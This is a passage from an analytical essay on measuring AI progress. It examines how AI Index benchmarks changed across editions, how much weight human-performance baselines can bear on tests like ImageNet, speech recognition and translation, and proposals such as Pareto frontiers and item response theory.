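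| Image generation | – | – | Added | Different image set |
| Labelling street scenes (Cityscapes) | – | – | Added | Kept |
| Activities in video (ActivityNet) | – | – | Added | Kept |
| Omniglot (learning new concepts) | – | – | Added | Dropped |
| Computation used in training | – | – | Added | Dropped |

ImageNet accuracy is the only measure in all four editions that tracks how well systems do the same task, and even its test data and scoring changed.

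In 2018, Shoham and colleagues wrote that their report "refreshes last year's metrics", but it included only three of those eight metrics. Neither the technical chapter nor its appendix explains why the other five were dropped. They said they added COCO because researchers had moved on to harder vision tasks after the ImageNet contest. In 2019, Perrault and colleagues also promised to update previous measures, but their technical chapter left out parsing and COCO's object-outlining task without comment.

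These choices are hard to explain with one rule. The editors dropped visual question answering in 2018, when the best system still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong and the yearly contest was still running. Neither saturation nor a lack of new results explains that decision. In 2021 the editors kept SQuAD, on which machines had passed the human score, and dropped ARC. When ARC last appeared, the best system was still missing about a third of its harder questions.

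### A gap at the wrong moment

SQuAD, Stanford's reading test, shows what a missing year can cost. A program answers questions by picking out words from a Wikipedia article. Its score is called F1, and it combines precision *p*, the share of the program's words that are in the correct answer, with recall *r*, the share of the correct answer that the program found:

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

If the correct answer has four words and a program gives five, three of which are in the correct answer, then precision (*p*) is 60%, recall (*r*) is 75% and F1 is 67%.

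According to the AI Index's 2021 edition, the best system passed the human F1 score of 91.2 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, in September 2018. The 2018 report, published that December, omitted SQuAD and so missed this result. Because SQuAD's makers kept a public leaderboard, the 2019 report could bring the measure back with the full series of scores, from 67 in August 2016 to 95 in May 2019.

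The missing VQA result is just as easy to recover. The best accuracy in 2019 was 75.28%, a gain of 2.85 points, so it must have been about 72.4% in 2018. Dropping a measure from a report does not retire the task if someone else is still collecting the scores.

The reports tracked parsing more carefully before dropping it. Shoham and colleagues added new results to the 2017 data from Ruder's NLP-progress table and their own literature search. Early researchers had often tested their programs only on sentences of fewer than 40 words, partly to save computing time. The report therefore has separate lines for those sentences and for all sentences, so that a change in the test doesn't look like a change in the programs. On all sentences, F1 rose by nine points between 2003 and 2018.

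### ImageNet after the contest

After the ImageNet contest closed, researchers published scores for the 2012 validation photographs, whose labels are public. Shoham and colleagues drew one chart with a line for the contest's test-set results from 2010 to 2017 and another for validation results from 2012 to 2018, taken from seven papers.

They warned that there was no longer a held-out test set for checking the models. Teams could now pick the version of a network that scored best on the validation photographs and publish that score, which would be partly due to luck.

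Drawing two lines was better than joining them, but readers could have learned more from the six years of overlap. Several of the seven papers describe networks that won the contest, including AlexNet and Microsoft's 2015 network. Comparing each network's validation and test scores would have shown roughly how much the validation set overstated its accuracy. Shoham and colleagues didn't do this, and wrote only that continuity was possible "given some finessing". Recht and colleagues' finding that gains on ImageNet carried over to new photographs is somewhat reassuring.

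The technical chapter of the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) has no test-set line. The main chart now uses top-1 accuracy, with separate points for systems trained on extra photographs. The top-5 results are in the appendix.

Top-1 accuracy had much more room to improve than top-5 accuracy. By the 2021 edition, the best top-5 accuracy without extra training data was 97.9% on the validation set, compared with 97.75% on the test set for the last contest winner in 2017. A 0.15-point difference between two sets of photographs is no evidence of progress. The best top-1 accuracy without extra data had reached 86.5%, compared with 82.9% for the best model that Recht and colleagues had tested. Switching to top-1 accuracy made continuing progress visible, but it also meant that accuracy appears to drop by more than ten points between the 2018 and 2019 charts.

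### Three versions of training time

The 2018 report added the time needed to train a network on ImageNet to a high accuracy. This measures the speed of research more than the ability of the trained network, and it depends on how many chips a team can afford. The series appears under the same name in three editions, each time with data from a different source.

| Edition | Source | First figure | Last figure |
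|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Research papers | 60 minutes, June 2017 | 3.7 minutes, November 2018 |
| 2019 | DAWNBench, a Stanford contest on rented computers | About 3 hours, October 2017 | 88 seconds, July 2019 |
| 2021 | MLPerf, an industry contest | 6.2 minutes, December 2018 | 47 seconds, July 2020 |

Someone who joined the first and third rows would conclude that training became slower at the end of 2018. The middle row itself combines results from two benchmarks. DAWNBench counted a network as trained at 93% top-5 accuracy, but the 88-second figure comes from MLPerf, which used a top-1 target. The AI Index notes this under the chart, but the headline gives the drop from three hours to 88 seconds without mentioning the change. It also gives the period as a year and a half, although October 2017 to July 2019 is 21 months.

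The 2021 edition has the most useful version because it also gives the number of chips. The best time fell from 6.2 minutes to 47 seconds, a factor of about eight, while the number of chips grew from 640 to 4,096. Total chip time fell only 19%, from 3,968 chip-minutes to about 3,209, so nearly all the gain in speed came from using more hardware at once. The chips themselves had also changed, so even the 19% saving can't be credited to better methods.

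The costs are slightly less clear because the two later editions give different starting points, though both took their figures from DAWNBench. For October 2017, the 2019 edition gives $2,323 and the 2021 edition about $1,100. The cost fell to $12 by September 2018 and later to $7.43, a large drop from either starting point.

### Translation and the fall of 2017

WMT, a yearly workshop on machine translation, gives contestants new articles to translate each time. Its main evaluation ranks that year's entries against each other, so it can't show whether one year's winner is better than the previous year's. Shoham and colleagues instead used BLEU, the automatic score that EFF had also used. On their chart, the English-to-German score was 3.5 times as high in 2018 as in 2008, and the German-to-English score 2.5 times as high.

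Both scores fell sharply in 2017. Shoham and colleagues thought it unlikely that translation programs had become worse and attributed part of the drop to the new articles. They added that the 2017 scores were still above those of 2015.

Their explanation is very plausible, but if hard articles pulled the scores down in 2017, easy ones may also have pushed them up in 2016. Retesting old programs on the new articles, as Eckersley and Nasser had proposed for the Loebner Prize, would have separated the effect of the articles' difficulty from that of changes in the programs.

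In the appendix, Shoham and colleagues go further and warn that BLEU "cannot be used across corpuses" (different collections of text). This warning is hard to reconcile with the headline figure of 3.5. Where possible, they also preferred a program that did well in both translation directions, so some points on the chart may lie below that year's best score. A rise of this size over ten years probably reflects much better translation, but it does not show that translations became 3.5 times as good.

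The 2019 AI Index report replaced WMT with data from Intento, a company that compares commercial translation services. Intento's score, hLEPOR, measures how close a translation is to a human one, and the report ranks the best online service for each of 48 language pairs. By 2021 the technical chapter tracked only the number of translation services on sale, not their quality. That number had grown from eight in 2017 to 28 in 2020.

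### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, which appeared in May 2018, combines nine language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. Each task has its own metric, and the overall score is the average of the task scores. A system that gains nine points on one task and none on the other eight therefore gains one point overall.

The 2018 report's chart for GLUE has results from only three dates. By October 2018, systems had closed about half the gap between the first published baseline and the estimated non-expert human score of about 90. Sam Bowman of New York University, whose group developed the test, told the Index that no large community had formed around it yet. Systems passed the human score in June 2019.

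By then Bowman and his colleagues had released SuperGLUE, which had harder and more varied tasks. Within five months, Google's T5 scored 88.9 on it, compared with 89.8 for people. Microsoft's DeBERTa reached 90.3 by January 2021.

Bowman said in the 2019 report that researchers were solving hard tests "just about as fast as we can dream them up". He did not think they had solved language understanding in any satisfying way. He said they could see clear weaknesses in current methods but had no clear and fair way to measure them. The report added that a successful model might be exploiting statistical patterns in a test's data.

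GLUE went from its launch to the human score in 13 months, so a yearly report could use it to separate the leading systems in only one or two editions. Scores on its successor, SuperGLUE, didn't continue GLUE's trend line, because an 89 on SuperGLUE represents more ability than an 89 on GLUE, and neither report offers a conversion. Averages also hide which tasks have improved. The AI Index stressed in 2021 that DeBERTa's lead did not mean machines had beaten people on every task in SuperGLUE.

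ARC remained a challenge for longer because its makers limited its Challenge Set to science questions that two simple programs both got wrong. The best score was 27% when ARC appeared in April 2018, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It reached 42% that November and 67.7% by September 2019.

### The Vibrancy Index

The first two reports also had a single number for the whole field, the AI Vibrancy Index. It combined the number of AI papers *P*, enrolment in introductory courses *E* and venture-capital investment in AI start-ups *I*, each divided by its level in 2010:

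*V* = (*P*/*P*₂₀₁₀ + *E*/*E*₂₀₁₀ + *I*/*I*₂₀₁₀) / 3

None of the three tracks what AI systems can do, so the index could have gone up even if every program had stopped improving in 2012. Shoham and colleagues called the index exploratory and presented it as a measure of the "liveliness" of AI as a field, not of capability.

Even as a measure of activity, the index had problems. Its components had equal weights, but each was measured relative to its 2010 level, so the one that had grown fastest dominated the average. If papers doubled, enrolment grew fivefold and investment grew 14-fold, the index would be 7, and investment would account for two-thirds of it. Shoham and colleagues acknowledged that investment largely drove the real index. When they checked 109 of the start-ups in their data, only 68 seemed to develop AI systems, while the rest probably just used them. Universities also told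 them that enrolment depended mostly on how many places they could offer rather than on student demand.

The 2017 version used enrolment at Stanford alone, and the 2018 version used several American universities, so an increase between the two could come from the added universities. In 2019, Perrault and colleagues released a Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which compares countries on 34 indicators and lets readers choose the weights. The tool kept the name but had a different purpose, since ranking countries doesn't show how fast the whole field is moving.

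### What the experts missed

In the 2018 report's "What's Missing?" section, three researchers suggested additions. Francesca Rossi of IBM wanted measures of common sense and of the ability to sustain a conversation. Among other tests, she proposed Aristo's science exams, which EFF had already recorded. She also wanted to track work on cause and effect by counting papers with relevant titles, which would have been another measure of activity.

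Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected to the Index's tracking of industrial robot shipments because most of these robots contain little or no AI. He suggested counting robots that do use it, such as drones and Roomba vacuum cleaners. According to the report's appendix, nobody knew what share of the industrial robots ran AI software. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales asked for figures on government spending and military use.

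Most of these suggestions would have made the Index broader without making its performance series last longer. The "Measurement Questions" at the end of the 2019 technical chapter were more relevant to making the series last. The editors asked for metrics of efficiency, since many of the new methods used enormous amounts of data and computation. They also asked how to weight the parts of a test like GLUE, and how to measure tasks on which there is no progress.

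Efficiency mattered because a chart of the best scores can't show how much of the improvement came from extra computation, and the same chapter reported that computation for the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. (That is about 18 doublings, or just over five years, so the figure describes the period to about 2017, not 2019.)

The question about tasks without progress reveals a bias in efforts to measure AI progress. As the editors pointed out, many measures exist because developers can already build systems that partly solve the task. A report built from such measures will show progress nearly everywhere, and Shoham and colleagues did find performance "improving across the board". EFF had dealt with this by listing problems that had no metric.

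The 2019 chapter had one good counterexample, Omniglot, a set of five tasks that test whether a program can learn new concepts from very few examples. Programs had improved at recognising a new character after seeing it once, but less so at the other four tasks. Brenden Lake, who created the test, said it had no official leaderboard and that one number couldn't capture progress on it. The next edition did not include Omniglot.

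### What survived in later editions

Of the eight measures from 2017, ImageNet, VQA and SQuAD continued in 2021 as recognisable series. Speech recognition returned, but it was tested on LibriSpeech's audiobooks instead of the telephone calls used in the 2017 series, so the results can't be combined into one series. The COCO scores are just as easy to misread because they cover different tasks. The 2018 chart shows average precision of nearly 0.5 for outlining objects, while the 2021 edition gives 80.8% for locating joints and other points on the body.

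SAT solving and theorem proving returned with new metrics for benchmarks that change over time. The editors explained that most measures show the best system at each date on a fixed benchmark. The new metrics also divide the credit for a group's results among individual systems. This was the first time the Index had accounted for changing tests in the measurement itself.

The 2021 edition also describes a rule for adding new tests. For three harder variants of ImageNet, including one with distorted photographs and one with drawings, it says the plan was to wait a couple of years until there were enough results to make a chart. Under that rule, GLUE would not have been included until 2020, when machines had already passed the human score. Waiting allows a chart to show change over time, but systems may have nearly mastered the test before readers see it.

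Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth edition. Its technical summary, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), charts selected benchmarks against human performance from 2012 to 2025. The starting date suggests that ImageNet is still among them, since its validation series also began in 2012, but much of the attention has moved to other tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year, and the editors report that tests meant to last for years now saturate within months.

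The 2026 edition also uses Arena, which computes Elo-style ratings from people's votes on models' answers. In March 2026, four companies were within 22 points of each other. By the usual Elo formula, the top one would win only about 53% of comparisons with the fourth. Unlike percentage scores, these ratings have no ceiling, but as with the chess and Go lists, it is hard to keep the scale fixed as old competitors leave.

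## Could human performance serve as a common yardstick?

Elo ratings, word error rates and Atari scores can't be averaged because they measure different things. A record that covers several fields needs a shared unit, and the only obvious candidate was human performance on the same tests. A reader who has never heard of Switchboard can still understand that a program transcribes it as well as a professional. Some of EFF's "solved" marks relied on such comparisons, and Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* described the first AI Index as partly an assessment of progress toward "human-level performance".

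### Scores as a percentage of human

DeepMind turned the idea into a formula in 2015, when it tested its DQN program on 49 Atari games. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives it as

human-normalised score = 100 × (program − random) / (human − random)

where "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random and "human" is the score of a professional games tester. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the tester scored 30.5. A program that scores 16.1 therefore gets 100 × 14.4/28.8 = 50%. Researchers still use these reference scores, for example in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

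The percentages are less comparable than they look. A game of Pong ends at 21 points, so the largest possible win scores only 118%. In Ms. Pac-Man, a program from the company Maluuba reached the maximum of 999,900 points in 2017, which is about 15,000%. DQN's score of 1,620 on Alien is 20%. A program with all three results would have a median of 118% and a mean of about 5,060%, almost entirely because of Ms. Pac-Man. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes another common summary, which caps each game at 100% before averaging. The capped average here would be 73%, and it ignores any improvement beyond the tester's score.

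The tester also scored far below the best human players. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put world records for 58 games on the same scale and found a median of 4,400%, meaning that in a typical game the record holder was 44 times as far above random play as the tester. Rainbow, a leading program, had a median of 200%, which is above the tester but far below the records. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) replaces the tester's score in the formula with the world record. This baseline is much more demanding, but a record is the best of many attempts by enthusiasts and is a poor guide to how people usually play.

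### The person behind ImageNet's 5%

The human error rate on ImageNet, usually given as about 5%, comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a photograph beside a list of the 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. Their first annotator practised on 500 photographs, labelled 1,500 more at about one a minute, and had a top-5 error of 5.1%. A second annotator practised on 100, labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0%. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list.

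Both annotators labelled 204 of the photographs, and on all but 2.4% of these at least one of them was right. The date at which machines passed "human level" depends heavily on which of the three figures one uses:

| Human baseline | Top-5 error | First contest winner to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 12.0% | 2013 (11.7%) |
| First annotator | 5.1% | 2015 (3.57%) |
| Either annotator right | 2.4% | 2017 (2.25%) |

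The last row favors people because the pair gets ten guesses instead of five. The shared photographs were also probably easier than average, since Google's 2014 network had an error of 4.9% on them and 6.7% on the whole test. Even without that row, the crossing dates for two people who did the same task with different amounts of practice are two years apart.

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* became the first paper to claim to have passed the human figure, reporting an error of 4.94%, which was 0.16 points lower. The human figure was based on 1,500 photographs and has a standard error of nearly 0.6 points, so this lead is no evidence that the network was better than even this one annotator. The paper also cautioned that its result did not mean machines saw better than people in general.

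Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) made a much more careful comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Five of the researchers trained themselves on 3,000 photographs, with a 400-page labelling guide and advice from a dog-show judge. Each then labelled 1,000 original ImageNet photographs and 1,000 from the newer test set by Recht and colleagues. The researchers accepted any correct label, because about 18% of the original photographs they reviewed had more than one.

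The five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3% on the original photographs, and the best network scored 95.5%. On the newer photographs, the people's scores changed by less than a point, while the network's fell to 89.6%, below all five of them. On this evidence, networks caught up with the best-trained person only around 2020, and only on the original test. The five people were 3 to 9% better than the networks that first prompted claims of superhuman accuracy in 2015.

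The experiment favours people in one respect, because three of the labellers had earlier helped decide which answers were correct. Those three waited six months before starting their training, and the other two had not seen the test photographs. One of the other two got the highest score on the original set, so memory is unlikely to explain the result.

### Two human error rates for the same telephone calls

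Microsoft and IBM both measured how accurately people transcribed the same recordings, but they disagreed about whether machines had caught up. For *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Microsoft had its usual transcription service transcribe the recordings, with one person typing and a second correcting. The transcribers got no special instructions and heard short segments from one side of the conversation.

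In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) thought Microsoft's human error rate looked high. IBM's supplier chose three transcribers with good records, taught them the conventions of the official transcripts and had a fourth check their work. The first three spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech. The table gives word error rates for Switchboard (calls between strangers) and CallHome (calls between friends and relatives).

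| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

The Switchboard test has about 21,400 words, so Microsoft's system made roughly 21 fewer word errors than the human transcribers. Stolcke and Droppo, who worked on the Microsoft project, confirmed in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) that the difference was not statistically significant.

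IBM's figure is also biased, because its researchers picked the best transcriber after seeing the test results. The three transcribers had error rates of 5.6%, 5.1% and 5.2% after checking, so IBM's system was slightly better than one of them. On CallHome, all three did much better than both systems. Stolcke and Droppo suggested that hearing the whole conversation may have helped the transcribers.

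More effort would probably lower the human error rate further. Stolcke and Droppo pointed out that one could hire more transcribers or let them discuss difficult passages, and asked "where to draw the line on human effort". The 5.9% rate was a sensible baseline for Microsoft's purpose, replacing an ordinary transcription service, but it was too high to represent the limit of human ability. The AI Index (2017) chose 5.1%.

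*Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) reports that the best published system had reached 4.3% by 2022. That is below both human figures, but very careful transcribers had disagreed on 4.1 to 4.5% of words in similar recordings. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that conversational speech has no objective answer key other than human transcripts. Near 4%, some of the remaining "errors" may be words that another competent listener would transcribe the same way the system did.

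### Crowdworkers and disagreement

Disagreement also lowered the human scores on language tests. On SQuAD, the reading test, the 2017 report gives a human score of 82.3% for exact matches and 91.2 on F1, which gives partial credit. Two people who answer "in 1066" and "1066" have both understood the passage, but their answers don't match exactly. A program can gain several points by learning which version the answer key usually uses, and can pass the human score partly for that reason.

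The AI Index makes a similar point about VQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, where paraphrases and spelling mistakes keep the human score well below 100%.

GLUE's human score was an estimate of non-expert performance. For SuperGLUE, the researchers hired Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel a sample of each test set. These baselines measure the performance of paid non-specialists working from a given set of instructions, so a program that beats them may still fall short of a careful expert.

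### Did machine translation reach human parity?

Microsoft claimed in March 2018 that its system had matched people at translating news from Chinese into English. Its evaluators rated translations one sentence at a time, and their scores for the system did not differ significantly from their scores for human translators. The AI Index (2018) added the result to its list of human-level milestones.

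Later that year, Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's output with human translations. The translators had no significant preference for the human versions when judging how well isolated sentences conveyed the original meaning, but they preferred the human versions when judging whole articles. Some mistakes can't be seen in a single sentence, such as translating the same name in two ways.

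Toral and colleagues found that about half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. On sentences first written in Chinese, human translations were better than machine translations. Professional translators also agreed with each other more than non-experts did and distinguished more clearly between human and machine translations.

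The re-evaluations are convincing because they changed the conditions in ways that matter to readers of news. They also show a weakness in defining parity as the absence of a significant difference. Careless raters or a small sample make parity easier to reach, because noise hides real differences. Microsoft's system was still a large advance, but its result supported only a claim about isolated sentences on that test.

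### The AI Index's milestones

The AI Index's milestone list had 11 entries in 2017, 15 in 2018 and 18 in 2019. Eight of the first 11 were games, if the quiz show *Jeopardy!* counts as one. "Human level" means very different things across the entries. In chess and Go, programs beat world-class players. The Dota 2 entry records wins over amateurs by a team of programs that had lost to professionals. The ImageNet entry uses the single annotator's 5% error rate. The entry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has no human score.

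Even the dates are approximate. The 2019 list puts ImageNet under 2016, but the same chapter gives 2015 as the year a method first surpassed human performance on it. The list also repeats the translation claim but omits the re-evaluations.

The entry on grading prostate cancer is one of the most informative because it shows who took the test and how much their accuracy varied, which a bare claim of human-level performance leaves out. Google's system was 70% accurate, compared with an average of 61% for American general pathologists, and it was more accurate than eight of the ten strong pathologists who had graded every sample.

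The editors warned from the start that the achievements "say nothing about the ability of these systems to generalize". They noted that a person who can read Chinese characters would probably also understand spoken Chinese and know something about Chinese culture, while a program that reads the characters may do neither. People who have one ability tend to have related ones, so a person's test score is better evidence of how they would do on other tasks than the same score from a program.

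### What the yardstick can measure

Human performance is useful for a long record because it is easy to understand and doesn't depend on the units of any one benchmark. People also change much more slowly than software, so researchers can test them again years later, as Shankar and colleagues did. But human performance is a poor measure of the rate of progress. It works best for recording the date when a system reached human level on a test, with a note of which people took the test and under what conditions.

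A gain of ten points on a human-normalised scale, where 0% is random guessing or play and 100% is human performance, means something quite different from one test to another. On ImageNet, five random guesses among 1,000 categories have an error of 99.5%, and the human error is 5.1%. The winning system of 2012 therefore scores 88% and that of 2017 scores 103%, a gain of only 15 points for a sevenfold fall in errors. Even a perfect system would score only 105%, whereas scores on Ms. Pac-Man go up to 15,000%.

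Progress also continues after programs surpass human performance. AlphaGo Zero beat the original AlphaGo 100–0 in 2017, but the two would look equal in a record of only whether programs had reached human level.

Recent proposals mostly address the quality of the baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took a test, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and how much time they had. It also asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why. These details would have made the dispute between Microsoft and IBM much easier to follow, but reporting them doesn't improve a small or unsuitable sample.

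*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the AI system. This would settle who counts as "human", but it would set a low bar for specialist tasks. Few adults can tell 120 breeds of dog apart, and most would lose to a chess program from the 1980s. With a large sample, researchers could report the share of people a program outperforms, rather than a single date on which it passed human performance. That share would reach 100% once the program beat everyone in the sample, so it could not show any further improvement.

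## What theories of measuring AI progress were proposed?

Human baselines make different tests easier to compare, but they don't show why scores rise or what resources the gains required. Between 2007 and 2019, several researchers proposed broader theories of measurement. Some wanted a record to include the resources used to achieve each result. Others thought it should track abilities or intelligence itself instead of tasks.

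### Inputs and outputs

Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, argued that predictions of both an intelligence explosion and mass unemployment relied on theories of progress too vague to test. Benchmarks measured how well a system performed, but not what had made it better. He wanted a model linking results on each task to hardware, training data and human effort. A forecaster could then ask what would happen if one of these inputs grew more slowly, instead of just extrapolating from past results.

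Brundage pointed out that faster hardware improves results directly and also speeds up the search for algorithms, because researchers can try more ideas. Experiments that run old and new programs on old and new computers miss this indirect effect, because gains from a new algorithm count as software progress even if nobody could have found it without fast machines.

Researchers' work causes AI progress, but a score is less impressive if people had to tune the program by hand to get it. DQN's Atari results impressed people partly because nobody had adjusted its settings for each game. Brundage therefore preferred to speak of several "states of the art", such as the best result on an ordinary home computer and the best result on the world's largest cluster.

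He suggested accounting for generality with a hierarchy that has single tasks at the bottom, abilities such as perception and language in the middle, and general intelligence at the top. Good scores at the bottom don't simply add up, because one program that handles language well and another that perceives well do not make a system that can replace a customer service worker who does both. His model would include a term for each pair of abilities, positive if they help each other and negative if they are hard to combine.

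An obvious objection to Brundage's framework is that it has so many interacting parts that it can fit almost any history until someone measures them. He offered no equations or data, and called for others to gather figures on research effort, hardware and training data. Nobody seems to have built a dated record following his plan before 2020. Eckersley and Nasser drew on his work for EFF's notebook, but they tracked scores and dates, not inputs. Their metric for generality was pass-or-fail, whereas Brundage wanted measures that show degrees of progress.

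### What a score costs

Three years later Brundage and five colleagues worked out the input side in more detail. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, listed eight resources that an AI system may need: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human help, computation, network access and time. In the simplest case, a system's value to a user is

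*U* = *B*(*ψ*) − Σ *Cₓ*(*rₓ*)

where *B* is the benefit of performance *ψ*, and *Cₓ* is the cost of using an amount *rₓ* of resource *x*. Users have different costs. A large company may welcome a small gain in accuracy that takes far more computing, while a student may have no use for it.

When nobody knows the users' costs, one can still look at the *Pareto frontier*. A system is on the frontier if no other system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Here is an invented case with two measures:

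| Program | Accuracy | Computing cost | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10 | Yes |
| B | 85% | 100 | Yes |
| C | 84% | 200 | No, B is better and cheaper |
| D | 90% | 1,000 | Yes |

Suppose a new program reaches 85% accuracy at a cost of 20. A chart of best results would leave it out because it sets no accuracy record. But it replaces B on the frontier by matching B's accuracy at a fifth of the cost, and many users would care more about that reduction than about D.

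Martínez-Plumed and colleagues' vision example was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They plotted the error rates from 22 papers against power consumption and found most of the systems off the frontier, with exceptions that included some chips designed for efficiency. They also plotted MNIST errors by year using EFF's data, and pointed to a cluster of results after 2014 that were worse than the human level earlier systems had reached. Some of these later systems may have been cheaper or needed less data, but their results look pointless on a chart that compares them only on error.

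Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compared versions of AlphaGo on playing strength, computation and human input. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat the version that had played Fan Hui on all three measures. Only AlphaGo Zero and the version that played Lee Sedol were on the frontier. AlphaZero was not, although the researchers considered it a breakthrough because the same method also learned chess and shogi. The frontier did not account for generality, so it left out one of the period's main advances. Their measure of human input was also odd because it used the Elo ratings of the players a program had learned from, which show how good those players were rather than how much work they did.

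The Atari example came closest to a dated record. It used EFF's collection of papers and two later programs, Rainbow and Reactor, to trace the direction of research from 2013 to 2018. Researchers paid little attention to computation at first and later became more interested in efficiency. Its weak point is the data, because none of the 20 sets of results included hardware details and only three fully described the computation. For the rest, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues made rough estimates from the type of method or from comparisons in later papers.

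More complete reporting would cause another problem, because a frontier becomes less informative as measures are added. If 20 systems rank at random on two unrelated measures, on average about 3.6 will be on the frontier. With nine measures (performance and all eight resources), about 19.4 will be, and nearly every new system will count as progress. Real measures are related, so the effect is smaller in practice. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues proposed asking which trade-offs actual users want and ignoring the parts of the frontier that nobody values. That is reasonable, but it produces a different history of progress for each kind of user, and nobody had collected those preferences.

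Others came to share this concern. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a workshop where many participants contrasted improvement on a single metric with meaningful progress on a task. The workshop also covered the efficiency of AI models. Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of AlexNet is a simple version of the same idea, with computation as the only resource counted.

### Tasks and abilities

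A full account of costs still describes performance on particular tasks. Hernández-Orallo (2014) argued in *AI Evaluation* that measuring task performance is right for specialised systems, such as a program that only plays chess. General systems have to cope with tasks their designers did not foresee, so he thought researchers should test their abilities, meaning properties that help a system across a range of tasks.

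The difference matters for a long record because a program can do well on many tasks without any general ability. It only has to identify the type of problem and run a ready-made solution, which Hernández-Orallo calls the "big switch". In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote such a program in fewer than 1,000 lines. It averaged 96 on 12 IQ tests, close to the human average, but they stressed that it was not intelligent. Hernández-Orallo concluded that none of the tests then in use could show whether AI systems had become more intelligent over the years.

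One of the tools he recommended was *item response theory*, which psychologists use to design exams. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *c* is the chance of guessing correctly. The *discrimination*, *a*, determines how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If *a* is 1 and guessing is impossible, someone whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time. If *a* is 3, the figure is 95%.

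Suppose two questions have difficulties of 0 and 2, with *a* = 1 and *c* = 0 for both. Suppose also that an old program has an ability of 0 and a new one has an ability of 2.

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 50% | 12% |
| New program | 88% | 50% |

If the old benchmark consists of easy questions and its successor of hard ones, each program scores 50% on the benchmark of its own day. The raw scores show no progress, even though the programs' abilities differ by two units. With these settings, the formula is the Elo formula on a different scale, with questions in place of opponents. One unit of ability equals about 174 Elo rating points.

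The tutorial *Item Response Theory for NLP* lists two problems that are critical for AI. A system's estimated ability depends on the abilities of the other systems tested, as an Elo rating does, and the difficulty of a new question is unknown until systems have tried it. In *When AI Difficulty Is Easy*, Martínez-Plumed et al. used standard machine-learning methods to predict difficulty from the question itself in several areas of AI. This helps with new questions, but the predictor still learns from difficulties estimated with a particular group of systems.

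A more radical proposal is to calculate difficulty without testing anyone. The C-test, from the late 1990s, asks test-takers to continue sequences such as "a, d, g, j" (the answer is "m"). It rates each sequence's difficulty by the length and running time of the programs that can generate it. People did worse on the sequences rated as harder, which is some support for the scale. But Sanghi and Dowe's program undermined the idea that tests of this kind measure general intelligence in machines. The calculation can also take an enormous amount of computation. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) estimates that finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program would take more than two trillion program runs.

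Researchers applied item response theory to AI before 2020, but not to build a record of progress over time. *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues) treated individual examples as the questions and classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories) as the test-takers. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) analysed Atari games and a video-game contest, and added a measure of generality, which is high when a program reliably succeeds on easy problems and fails only on hard ones. A program that wins some difficult games and loses some easy ones could have the same average score but would count as less general.

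The main obstacle to a dated record was probably that the method needs results from many systems on the same questions, while most papers published only a total score. *β³-IRT* (2019) mentions in a footnote that a whole dataset can serve as one question with its own difficulty. This makes published totals usable, provided that enough systems have scores on more than one dataset. *Novel Applications of Item Response Theory for Analysing Data Set Complexity* (Pereira et al., 2025) used this approach to rate classifiers across datasets and choose two benchmarks of 30 datasets each.

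It is also hard to tell whether a test measures an ability at all. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo later had raters sort 36 AI tests for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The raters classed about half as tests of a task and half as tests of an ability, but this was one of the questions they disagreed on most. Most of the tests meant to measure an ability did not necessarily measure it reliably.

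### Defining intelligence itself

Some researchers hoped to avoid changing tasks altogether by starting from a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would not need revision as technology changed. They condensed about 70 existing definitions into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as

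*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*π*, *μ*)

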